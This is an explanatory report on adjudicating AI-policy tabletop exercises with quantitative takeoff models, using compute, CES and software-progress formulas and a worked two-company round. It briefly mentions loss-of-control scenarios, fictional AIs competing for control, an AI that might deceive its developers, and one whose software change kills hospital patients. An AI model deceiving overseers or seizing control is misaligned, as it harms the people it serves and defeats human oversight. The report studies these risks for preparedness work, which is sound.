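# Using Quantitative AI Takeoff and Timeline Models to Adjudicate Tabletop Exercises

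## Tabletop exercises, adjudication and models of AI progress

A tabletop exercise is a structured role-play in which people take the parts of governments, companies or AI systems and decide, round by round, what to do in a scenario. Hospitals, disaster agencies and company security teams use them to practise for events they cannot stage for real. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes small groups that work through a complex scenario under time pressure and report their responses aloud or through software. This format is much lighter than a technical drill on simulated computer networks.

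Senior people now take part in exercises about advanced AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France where fifteen to twenty officials at a time played Cabinet members in a crisis over AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants played US government departments that had ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. AI companies also run exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it holds "preparedness exercises".

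Most of the theory behind tabletop exercises comes from wargaming, a term that covers more than war. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. In some exercises, though, participants only talk through a prompt while someone takes notes, and their decisions don't affect what happens next. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) calls the shortest of these decision games, which take an hour or two. It places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames, which can last a week and take a year to plan. This report focuses on exercises in which the choices of one round shape the next, because only those require someone to work out what the choices led to.

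### What happens in a round

*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes the basic loop of a wargame. The players receive a situation, study it, decide what future they want to reach and choose a course of action. The game then produces a new situation, and the loop repeats. Each round represents a period of time in the scenario. The AI exercise that *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) used as a test bed had six rounds of one month each.

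An order is the choice a player submits for a round. A company might order its staff to move compute from research to safety, or a government might order export controls on chips. In Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues have run for years, each team may take two policy actions a turn and also decides how to divide its AI research effort. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. Simultaneous orders can conflict, so if one team buys chips in the same round that another bans their sale, the facilitator has to decide whether the chips arrived.

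The person who adjudicates a game is called the umpire. Sources also use the terms facilitator, game master, controller and adjudicator, sometimes for slightly different jobs. According to Allied Command Transformation, the adjudicator decides results and explains them to the players, while the facilitator keeps the game on time and within its rules. One person often does both jobs in a tabletop exercise, but a larger game may have a team of umpires, known as a white cell.

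### Rigid, free and semi-rigid adjudication

Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' choices. Turnitsa describes it as weighing the resources and actions each side has committed against those of its opponents to produce tangible effects, such as a unit lost or a bridge built. Players usually have to infer whether their larger plans are working. In an AI exercise, the umpire would likewise announce that a company's new system can do the work of its programmers, and leave the company to decide whether it is winning.

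Adjudication methods differ mainly in how much freedom the umpire has. In rigid adjudication, the umpire only applies fixed rules or tables. This limits the umpire's bias and can be quick, but the rules don't cover orders that their writers did not foresee. In free adjudication, the umpire decides using their own knowledge and judgement. This method can handle unexpected orders, and Turnitsa adds that an expert's account of a success or failure means more to players than a table of losses. However, it places a heavy load on umpires and allows their opinions to influence the outcome.

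Semi-rigid adjudication combines rigid and free adjudication. The rules give a result, which the umpire may change. This does not save time because, as Turnitsa points out, the staff must still deliberate as they would in a free game, and must also enter data into the system and read its results. In some other games, the players themselves argue over what would happen. In a matrix game, for instance, they give reasons for and against an action's success, the umpire turns the arguments into odds, and a die roll decides the outcome.

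A rigid method can also be either deterministic, returning the same result every time, or stochastic, drawing a result at random from a range. Turnitsa gives the example of a naval gun that fires a hundred rounds, each with a one in four chance of hitting. A deterministic rule awards twenty-five hits, while a stochastic rule uses a random roll to decide how many rounds hit.

Epstein tested how much an umpire's freedom affects the consistency of its rulings. AI systems umpired the same 378 player actions from nine scripted games twice, with the dice rolls kept fixed. When the AI umpire could only adjust a number from the rule book, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed on the second run. When it set the number on its own, 14 to 16 per cent changed. If the rule book had been applied without adjustment, no outcomes would have changed. The test did not use human umpires or measure whether the rulings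 were right, but it gives a rough estimate of an effect that wargamers had mostly argued about from experience.

Computed adjudication, in which a spreadsheet or simulation model calculates the result of the orders, is at the rigid end of the range. *Adjudication*, notes for a wargaming course that the Naval Postgraduate School taught in Canberra in 2020, likens computer combat simulations to the thick rule books of the nineteenth century, except that the players see a user interface instead of the rules. The notes also point out that when each unit has a fixed number for its strength, the umpire has less to judge because the designer already made some of those judgements in choosing the numbers.

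### Outcomes for players, data for analysts

Adjudication serves two purposes, which can conflict. One is to give the players an outcome so that they can continue. According to *Adjudication*, a ruling must be plausible and timely to do this, and how plausible it must be depends on the players. Some accept any reasonable ruling, while others object to the smallest departure from what they expected.

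The other purpose is to give analysts usable data. A replay of events is rarely enough for them. They also need the reasoning behind each order and records good enough to trace an odd result to its source. Suppose a company falls behind in round three. Readers of the final report will want to know whether it fell behind because it had moved compute to safety or because the umpire had a hunch that it would. They can't tell unless someone recorded how the umpire reached the ruling.

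Allied Command Transformation sorts wargames along similar lines, into learning games, which give players experience in making decisions, and analytic games, which give a sponsor information about decisions. A learning game can use a rough capability figure if it arrives before the players lose interest, but an analytic game needs a record of how the figure was produced. According to the handbook, players and sponsors must trust the adjudication in both kinds of game, and that trust matters more than an exact match with the real world. The handbook also warns that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive. A calculated capability figure would not change that, because the next group of players would enter different orders into the same spreadsheet.

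### Why AI progress is hard to adjudicate

For umpires of conventional battles, the US military maintains algorithms and data on what a given weapon does to a given target, and formulas for the losses of whole armies have been in use for a century. Nothing comparable exists for AI that helps to build better AI. Umpires have trends from the past few years, but no completed case of this process, which many scenarios depend on. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013), an article in the Naval War College Review, argued that the common methods become unreliable when a game explores a new kind of problem with little experience or data behind it. Its examples were information warfare and regional nuclear conflict, and AI progress fits the description at least as well.

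AI progress also compounds. A company's AI does part of the research that produces its next AI, so an umpire's mistake in one round carries into the next. An umpire who misjudges a river crossing misplaces only one unit, and later rounds may correct the error or make it irrelevant. Suppose one umpire thinks a company's AI capability doubles every round and another thinks it triples. After one round, the second umpire's figure is 50% higher. After five rounds, the first has the company at 32 times its starting level and the second at 243 times, so they are in effect running different exercises. Their estimates could diverge even faster if AI speeds up its own development, because the growth rate itself may then rise from round to round.

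The capability result also determines what every other player can do, including whether an attacker can get into a power grid, whether a government still has any bargaining power, and whether a rival's safety work comes too late. The second round of the European exercises introduced a competing model that was as capable as the first but had few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The governments lost the leverage they had held over the first developer. Shamir and colleagues had written this step into the scenario in advance, so no umpire had to judge whether it was plausible. When the players' own orders decide who reaches a level of capability and when, an umpire has to make that judgement during play.

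Downes-Martin criticises the assumption that adjudicators are impartial controllers and calls them "dominant players". This is close to literally true in an exercise about AI, where an umpire who grants one company a large jump in AI capabilities in round two may do more to decide the ending than any of the official players.

### Models of AI progress

Forecasters have built quantitative models of AI progress for their own purposes, and a designer would borrow these models for computed adjudication. The models share a small set of terms.

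Compute is computing power, which in practice means the chips a company can use. Companies use it to train new AI systems, run experiments and run existing systems, and a company that uses more for one of these has less for the others. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a company doubles its chips, and its researchers also find a way to get the same performance from half the calculation, its effective compute quadruples. This measure is useful to an umpire because it puts chip purchases and research breakthroughs on the same scale.

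The research speed-up, which some sources call the "AI R&D progress multiplier", is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a speed-up of three, a team makes a year's worth of progress in four months. The figure is easy to overstate. An AI that writes code ten times faster does not make research ten times faster if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments, or if they choose the wrong experiments.

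A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a given level of capability, and a takeoff model estimates how fast AI improves once it helps with its own development. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, presents a deliberately small timeline model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, covers both timelines and takeoff. Its timeline part starts from the growing length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and accounts for changes in the supply of compute and for the help that AI gives to research. Its takeoff part follows a project from the full automation of coding to the full automation of AI research and then to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some simulations that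 last step takes months, while in others the acceleration fades until more compute is available.

For an exercise, a timeline model can help to set the opening date and the level at which each player begins, while a takeoff model bears on what changes between rounds. Neither hands the umpire a finished ruling. METR names as one of the two key uncertainties how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate, and that is just the step from a number in a spreadsheet to an announcement that players can act on. (The other is how to measure progress in software.)

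The AI Futures Project does not treat its own model's output as final. It states that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of its members does not trust the model very much on timelines and trusts it even less on takeoff. Another ran it with personally chosen inputs and got a 43 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the full automation of coding within three years, then raised the figure to 60 per cent, largely because the model leaves out automation in chip production and the wider economy. In an exercise, replacing the model's result like this would be an override. An umpire using the same kind of model must also choose between the calculated capability result and their own judgement, but has much less time to decide because players are waiting to hear how capable their AI has become.

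## How takeoff models turn compute and research into capability

Most of the models an umpire might borrow describe the same loop, in which AI helps to produce better AI. Tom Davidson, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built an early formal version in 2023, the Full Takeoff Model, and later models have kept much of its structure. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, and its median estimate was about three years.

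An umpire who announces a figure like "20 per cent" needs to know what it measures. Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber performs many. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if the changes to workflow would be profitable and take less than a year. Full automation also requires enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker it replaces. An AI that can do half of all cognitive work has not automated that half if there are only enough chips to run one copy.

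The loop starts when spending buys computing hardware. Researchers use the hardware to run experiments that improve AI software. More hardware and better software both raise effective compute, which produces AI that can do more tasks. Some of those tasks are part of AI research, so research speeds up. As AI becomes more useful, it also attracts more investment, which buys more hardware.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, coded Davidson's model. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public playground where anyone can change the parameters and see graphs of the results. Epoch AI also used Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10,000 times with different parameter values to show the spread of outcomes. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, two of the model's main inputs are the effective compute that AI would need to automate everything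 and the gap between that level and the level needed to automate 20 per cent. Davidson estimated the first by comparison with the human brain.

### Spending buys compute

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the whole economy, treats the first step in detail. It starts from the price of an Nvidia H100, then the leading chip for training AI. The chip cost about $30,000 and performed roughly 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^18 a year for each dollar spent. A buyer who wants a few more chips pays about the same price for each.

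The world as a whole can't expand its compute so cheaply. A new chip factory takes about two years to build and needs scarce, specialised equipment, so *GATE* makes the cost of extra compute rise steeply with the speed of expansion. If the exponent in *GATE*'s cost formula is 3 and its scale parameter is 1 (values chosen here for illustration), doubling the world's stock of AI chips in a year costs 2.3 times the ordinary price of the added chips. Existing hardware also loses value quickly. Epoch AI cites a rate of around 30 per cent a year, so a company that stops buying chips falls behind even if its rivals only maintain their stock.

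If a round lasts one month, an umpire should not let a company turn a doubled budget into doubled compute before the round ends unless chips are already available to buy or rent. A government player can also affect how spending turns into compute, using export controls, subsidies or permits for data centres.

### Compute and labour improve software

Better software comes from research, which needs people or AI systems to design and code experiments, and compute to run them. Economists often combine two such inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

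R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- R is research effort, the combined input to research.
- L is labour, from humans and AI.
- C is the compute available for experiments.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of labour.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how far a company shifts its mix of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. A company short of chips can make up for the shortage with more labour if the elasticity is high, but if it is low, the extra labour will mostly sit idle for lack of chips.

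The difference is large when AI supplies a great deal of labour at once. Suppose a company's new system multiplies its research labour by 100, while its compute stays the same. If labour and compute have equal weight (a = 0.5), the formula gives these results:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 50.5 times | None |
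| 0 | 1 | 10 times | None |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 6.8 times | About 102 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to R = L^a × C^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. METR uses this form in its simplified model and gives the AI Futures Model's median ρ as about −0.15. One of the AI Futures forecasters objected to Cobb-Douglas because it allows unlimited compute to produce unlimited progress with a fixed number of researchers. METR replied that the ratio of labour to compute shifts by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the relevant period, so the choice makes little difference to most of its simulations. The choice matters most in the fastest simulations, however, and an exercise about takeoff is quite likely to follow one of them.

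Data have not settled the value. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from ten years of figures on four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

*GATE* avoids the problem by using money as the only input to research. Epoch AI argues that total spending becomes a better measure as AI takes over work from human researchers. That suits a game in which players submit budgets. It's a poor fit for one in which they choose between hiring researchers and buying chips, because *GATE* treats a dollar spent on either as the same dollar of research. (*GATE* does use a CES function elsewhere, to combine the different tasks in the economy, so that tasks AI can't do hold back total output.)

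### Ideas get harder to find

Research effort does not translate into progress at a fixed rate. The easiest improvements tend to come first, and later ones take more work. METR and the AI Futures Project both use a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

S′ = R × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work each unit of raw compute does compared with the starting date. S′ is how fast S is rising, and β (beta) is how quickly further improvements get harder. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, R/S^β. If β is zero, constant research effort produces constant percentage growth. If β is 0.5, once software is four times as efficient, the company needs twice the research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. METR draws values of β between 0.3 and 1.

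In a game, this law limits what a player gets from a single burst of research. A company that doubles its research effort for one round doubles its software growth rate at first. When the effort returns to normal, the company keeps the better software, but growth is slower than before the burst because it has used up some of the easier ideas. An umpire who adds a fixed bonus for each research order will be too generous in later rounds.

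*GATE* uses the same kind of law but raises research spending to a power, which allows for diminishing returns to spending more at one time. It also sets a maximum software efficiency and slows growth in proportion to how much of the distance to that maximum has been covered, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the maximum is a million times the starting level, software that has become a thousand times more efficient is halfway there and improves at half the speed it otherwise would.

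### Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do

In symbols, effective compute is E = C × S. A better algorithm raises S for every chip a company already owns, while a better chip design raises C only when the company buys new chips. A player who steals a rival's algorithms can therefore gain within a single round, but a player who steals a chip design has to wait for a factory to make the chips.

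Turning effective compute into an automated share of tasks requires another formula. *GATE* uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/E)/G)

- f is the share of tasks that AI can automate.
- f₀ is the share at the start.
- E is the effective compute behind the most capable system.
- T is the effective compute needed to automate every task.
- G is the number of tenfold increases between the point where automation starts to rise and T.

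The formula applies between those two points. Below the lower point the share stays at f₀, and above the upper point it is 100 per cent. If 10 per cent of tasks are automated at the start and the gap is four tenfold increases in effective compute, each increase automates another 22.5 per cent of tasks. If the gap is two, each increase automates another 45 per cent. By choosing G, a designer also chooses how many rounds the players have between the first serious effects of AI and full automation.

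METR uses an S-shaped curve instead:

f = 1/(1 + (H/E)^v)

Here H is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of AI research tasks, and v is how steeply automation rises with effective compute. METR's range for v means that going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. METR's curve approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. By default, the AI Futures Model's curve for coding levels off above 100 per cent, so its simulations reach a point where AI does all the coding.

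The two formulas also count different tasks. *GATE*'s share covers work across the economy, while METR's covers only AI research and development. If a spreadsheet based on METR's model returns a share of 90 per cent, the umpire knows a lot about how the company will build its next system, but still has to judge whether the current one could run a ministry or break into a power grid.

A player's choice between training and running AI also affects capability. In *GATE*, a company can make up for a smaller training run by letting the system compute for longer on each task. In one of Epoch AI's examples, up to 100 times more computation at run time has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run. This substitution has limits, and the company needs the extra computation every time the system does the task. A company that is behind could therefore match the leader on a few hard problems, but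 would struggle to do so across thousands of jobs at once.

### Automation speeds up research and brings in investment

The loop closes when AI does part of the research. METR's model assumes that people work only on tasks AI can't yet do, and that automated tasks never hold anyone up. If AI does half the tasks, the same staff can spread over the other half, which doubles labour on each. The multiplier is 1/(1 − f), so it is 10 when AI does 90 per cent of the tasks and 100 when it does 99 per cent. Putting this into the law of software progress gives METR's central equation:

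S′ = (L/(1 − f))^a × C^b × S^(1 − β)

L is now human labour alone, and a and b are the returns to labour and compute. METR assumes that labour accounts for 12 to 35 per cent of the combined returns. With a at 0.25, a hundredfold labour multiplier speeds up research by a factor of only 3.2 if compute and the level of software stay the same. An umpire who made a company's research 100 times faster because AI now does 99 per cent of its research tasks would, in this model, greatly overstate the speed-up.

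The AI Futures Model also multiplies research effort by research taste, a factor that METR leaves out. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Researchers who code faster still have to wait for chips, but better taste gets more from each experiment, so progress can continue on the same hardware. The AI Futures Project finds that its fastest takeoffs usually depend on better taste. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before. When only taste was improving, doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of the project's simulations using one forecaster's parameters. With that forecaster's median values, each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last.

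*GATE* calculates how much automation adds to economic output and reinvests part of the gain in chips and research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same loop can describe a single company, whose better AI earns revenue that pays for more compute. They add that AI companies' budgets currently depend more on what investors expect than on revenue. So in a game, a new system could double a company's budget before the system had earned anything, or a public scandal could halve the budget while the company's technology kept improving. The AI Futures Model has no such loop and takes compute growth as an input.

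### When the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists affiliated with the Elasticity Institute, examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop.

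Whether software's growth rate rises or falls depends on how much a one per cent improvement in software increases the amount of new improvement per month, counting all direct and indirect effects. If the increase is more than one per cent, the growth rate rises as software improves. If it is exactly one per cent, growth is exponential. If it is less, growth slows unless people or chips are added.

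Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this into a product of three numbers, which must exceed one:

1. The return to research compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year on the estimates they use, which gives a value of 1.
2. The response of capability to software uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points.
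3. The response of research to capability is how much one more index point raises research effort. This is the number they know least about.

Given the first two numbers, the threshold for the third is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To estimate how close AI companies were to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using AI. Spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is 9 per cent per point.

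The estimate falls short of the threshold even though Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high. However, the 9 per cent per index point is an average over a period in which they think the effect was growing, so the most recent points may be worth more. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. An umpire would mainly use the test to check a spreadsheet before play. If the product of the spreadsheet's three built-in numbers is more than one, the scenario will accelerate even when no player adds people or chips.

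Acceleration can also stop partway. Suppose a training method has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for that stage to zero, the method becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. A company in an exercise could advance rapidly in narrow capabilities while its products improved at an ordinary pace, so each company may need more than one capability score.

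### What players could control

The models were built for forecasting, and their inputs only partly match the orders that players give. The table compares the main ones.

| Model | Inputs a player could set | Main outputs | What is public | Who develops AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Spending on compute, hardware research and software research | Share of tasks automated over time; economic growth | Playground, mathematical description and code repository | All developers together |
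| *GATE* | Spending on chips and research; split between training and running AI | Automation, investment and economic output over time | Online sandbox and equations | One planner for the whole economy |
| AI Futures Project's model | The project's compute and research staff | Dates of milestones; research speed-up | Interactive website and explanation | The leading AI project |
| Cunningham and colleagues's model | Staff, data, and compute for training, experiments and running AI | Whether progress accelerates by itself | Paper with equations, in a public repository | One developer or one economy |

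The Full Takeoff Model's code is public, so a designer can change it and run it on a laptop during the exercise. The websites are convenient for trying out assumptions in advance, but a designer who wants to enter six players' orders every round would probably rebuild the equations in a spreadsheet. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* includes an online explorer for the models by Cunningham and colleagues and a game based on them.

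*GATE* is also difficult to use in an exercise because it simulates a planner who chooses the spending path that gives people the most consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop. In an exercise, the players make the spending decisions themselves, often badly. If a company unexpectedly stops buying chips in round three, the path that *GATE* calculated at the start no longer applies. Epoch AI designed the part of the model that turns spending into effective compute to work separately, so an exercise designer could use it without the planner.

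The AI Futures Model divides compute between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed proportions. If a player orders chips moved from one use to another, the adjudicator would therefore have to change one of the model's assumptions. The split has a large effect on research speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A player who moves compute from experiments to train one very large system may gain capability this round but lose research speed in the next.

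METR's simplified model is the easiest to connect to a game. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and METR wrote a simulation notebook for it. Its labour and compute inputs can change over time, so an umpire could enter new figures for each company every round. It is less useful for the end of a scenario because it is only a timeline model. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) concentrates on software progress after full automation, so its model is better suited to the last rounds of a long exercise.

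### One developer or several rivals

None of the four models in the table represents competing companies. The Full Takeoff Model measures the combined abilities of all AI systems, and the AI Futures Model follows only the leading project. Epoch AI chose a single planner for *GATE* to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". An exercise with two companies and two governments requires those choices, because it is usually about competition.

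The obvious solution is to run a separate copy of the model for each company. Whether a lead then grows or shrinks depends on the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose two companies have the same staff and chips, but one has software twice as efficient, and neither learns anything from the other. If a 1 per cent improvement in software increases the amount of new improvement by 0.5 per cent, the leader's percentage growth rate is 29 per cent lower than the follower's, and the gap closes. If the increase is 1.5 per cent, the leader's growth rate is 41 per cent higher, and the gap widens every round. The designer could therefore settle the race before play begins by choosing this number.

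Separate copies also leave out interactions between companies. Two players could buy the same chips, so the spreadsheet needs a shared supply and a rule for dividing it when players request more than is available. Each company's discoveries would also stay secret forever, whereas real researchers publish papers and change employers, and companies study each other's products, which helps the follower catch up. A designer has to decide how much of the leader's software advantage leaks each round, and how much less leaks if the leader uses its order to improve security.

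## A worked round, from players' orders to a capability figure

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, compete in an exercise where each round represents three months, or 90 days. The umpire keeps a spreadsheet with a column for each company. All its numbers are illustrative.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute (K) | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI-assisted labour (L) | 10 | 5 |
| Total compute | 1 | 0.5 |
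| Software | 1.5 | 1 |

Each row has its own unit. K is a company's compute for experiments relative to what A has at the start, while total compute is all its chips relative to all of A's, so A's two 1s stand for different amounts. An L of 10 means that A's researchers, with AI help, do as much work as ten times as many people would without it. Software means software efficiency, with B's starting level set to 1.

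Two formulas turn these inputs into progress:

s = √(K × L)

software gain = 3^(0.25 × s)

Here s is research speed. The first formula is Cobb-Douglas with equal weights for compute and labour, which gives labour more influence than METR's model does. In the second, 0.25 is a quarter of a year. A company with K and L both at 1 has a research speed of 1 and triples its software efficiency in a year. Tripling is fairly cautious, since METR assumes a fivefold annual growth rate in January 2026.

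### A moves compute to safety

If A changes nothing, its research speed is √(1 × 10) = 3.16. Over the round its software improves by a factor of 3^(0.25 × 3.16), or 2.38.

Now A's player orders the company to move 40 per cent of its research compute to safety. K falls to 0.6, research speed to √(0.6 × 10) = 2.45, and the software gain to 1.96 times. The 40 per cent cut in compute reduces research speed by only 23 per cent, because labour stays the same and speed scales with the square root of compute.

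Players may find a delay easier to understand than a growth factor. At the lower speed, A needs about 116 days to make the progress it would otherwise have made in 90, a delay of about 26 days if the compute stays on safety throughout. If A moves the compute back to research when the round ends, the delay is only about 20 days. The umpire should say which figure they mean.

The spreadsheet shows what A loses through this order, but not what A's safety team learned or whether A's next system is any less likely to deceive its developers. An umpire who reads out only the software figures would teach the players that safety work only sets them back.

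### B catches up by theft

B's research speed is √(0.5 × 5) = 1.58, and its software improves 1.54 times. Multiplying each company's total compute by its software gives its effective compute:

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 times |
| End, if A had not moved compute to safety | 3.58 | 0.77 | 4.6 times |
| End, with A's safety order | 2.94 | 0.77 | 3.8 times |
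| End, if B then steals A's software | 2.94 | 1.47 | 2.0 times |

A extends its lead even while devoting resources to safety, but then loses more than that gain to the theft. Both companies then have the same software, so A's only remaining advantage is having twice as many chips. Its lead would be 2 whether it had spent the round on research or on safety.

The result also depends on when B steals the software. The table puts the theft at the end of the round. If the theft comes first, B starts its research from a software level of 1.5 and finishes at 2.32, and A's lead is 2.5. Neither sequence is wrong, but the designer should choose one before play, because players will notice if it changes between rounds.

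The umpire must also decide what B took. If B copied A's algorithms, it must still train a system with them. If B copied the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), it can run A's current system almost at once, though on half as many chips. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company more than six months behind closes the gap by stealing weights.

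Theft should probably affect B's labour too. B's L of 5 could mean half of A's staff and equally good AI, or the same staff and weaker AI. In the second case, running A's system would raise B's L to 10 and its research speed in the next round from 1.58 to 2.24. The two formulas can't make this change because they treat L as an input. Someone has to enter a new L for each company between rounds or add a formula for automation like METR's. Otherwise the spreadsheet leaves out AI helping to build better AI, which is the main thing a takeoff model is for.

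The spreadsheet also leaves out diminishing returns. As long as K and L stay the same, software improves by the same factor every round, however good it already is. Without the safety order, A's software would improve by a factor of 32 in four rounds. If ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 0.5 in the law of software progress) and growth starts at the same pace, it would improve by a factor of only 7.5. The difference is easy to miss after one round, when the factor is 2.06 instead of 2.38.

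### Strikes on data centres

In one exercise run by the AI Futures Project, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's AI compute. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, more important, because a month of its production was now a larger share of the world's compute.

An umpire can calculate this effect from the stock of existing compute and the flow that factories add each month. Suppose the stock is 100 and production is 4 a month. If strikes destroy 60, the stock falls to 40, and monthly production rises from 4 per cent of the stock to 10 per cent, although the factories make no more chips than before. Replacing the loss takes 15 months, or five rounds. A government that seized all the factories' output for one round would get 12 units, which would be 23 per cent of the world's compute at the end of the round, compared with 11 per cent if the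 strikes had not happened.

A flow of 4 per cent a month is low by recent standards. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Both rates are equivalent to roughly 10 per cent a month. If production in the example were 10 a month, the same strikes would raise the flow from 10 to 25 per cent of the stock, and factories would replace the loss in six months. The starting ratio of production to stock therefore determines whether a strike holds AI back for most of the exercise or for two rounds.

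A designer who wants figures in real units could start from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. Dean counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the processing performance of an Nvidia H100 counts as two. Dean forecasts a world stock of 40 million at the end of 2026 and production of 60 million during 2027. However, the early years of the forecast now look slow, because Dean expected the stock to only roughly double in 2025.

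A strike on a single company affects several cells. Suppose A loses 60 per cent of its chips and cuts every use of them in proportion. Its total compute and its K both fall to 0.4. If the umpire leaves L at 10, research speed is √(0.4 × 10) = 2. But A's AI workers also run on chips, and if L falls to 4, research speed is only 1.26. The true figure is between these, because the human researchers are still working. An umpire who changes only total compute would leave A's research at full speed despite the loss of most of its chips.

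Effective compute is also a poor guide to what A's AI can do after a strike. The figure drops by 60 per cent at once, but the system A has trained is as skilled as before if a copy survives. A can run fewer copies of it and will take longer to train the next one. So the spreadsheet should have one cell for the effective compute used to train each company's best system and another for the amount the company has now.

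### From an order to an input

The safety order in the worked round gave a percentage and named the compute it applied to. Players seldom write orders that specific when the game lets them use their own words. In a game from Contrary Research, five teams secretly submit up to three orders a round in ordinary language, and an AI game master resolves them together. One sample order spends $15 billion on domestic chip factories and speeds up the permits. To use this order in a spreadsheet, an umpire has to decide how many chips the money produces and when they arrive.

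Each round of that game represents about six months. A chip factory takes two years to build, so the new chips would arrive after four of the game's six rounds, and the order would not change any compute figure until then. Faster permits might bring that date forward, or might have no effect if the factory is waiting for equipment. If the players spent the same $15 billion directly on chips, they could buy 750,000 H100-equivalents at Dean's projected total cost of $20,000 each in 2026. That is nearly 2 per cent of the projected world stock, and the purchase would depend on that many being for sale.

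Another sample order restricts exports of all chips above 50 teraflops, or 50 trillion calculations a second, to China and allied nations. That is about a twentieth of an H100's speed, so the order would also cover much weaker chips. Export controls reduce the flow of chips into China without affecting its existing stock, and the umpire has to judge how much of the flow they stop. Dean assumed that weak enforcement, smuggling and domestic production would keep China's share of the world's compute at about 12 per cent. An umpire who assumed strict enforcement would enter a much lower share for the same order.

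Even an order with a number can be ambiguous. Suppose A's player had written "move 40 per cent of our compute to safety". Dean projects that a leading company will use about 35 per cent of its compute for research experiments in 2027. If the player meant 40 per cent of research compute, the order would move 14 per cent of A's total. If the player meant 40 per cent of all compute, the order would move more than A's experiments use, so A would also have to cut training runs or service to customers.

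More modest orders cause much shorter delays. In the competition scenario, the company NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent after its AI makes a change to hospital software that leads to four deaths. If A gave the same order and took the extra compute entirely from experiments, K would fall by a seventh, and the delay would be about a week instead of 26 days. "Prioritise safety" could reasonably mean either order, so the umpire's interpretation would change the delay by almost three weeks.

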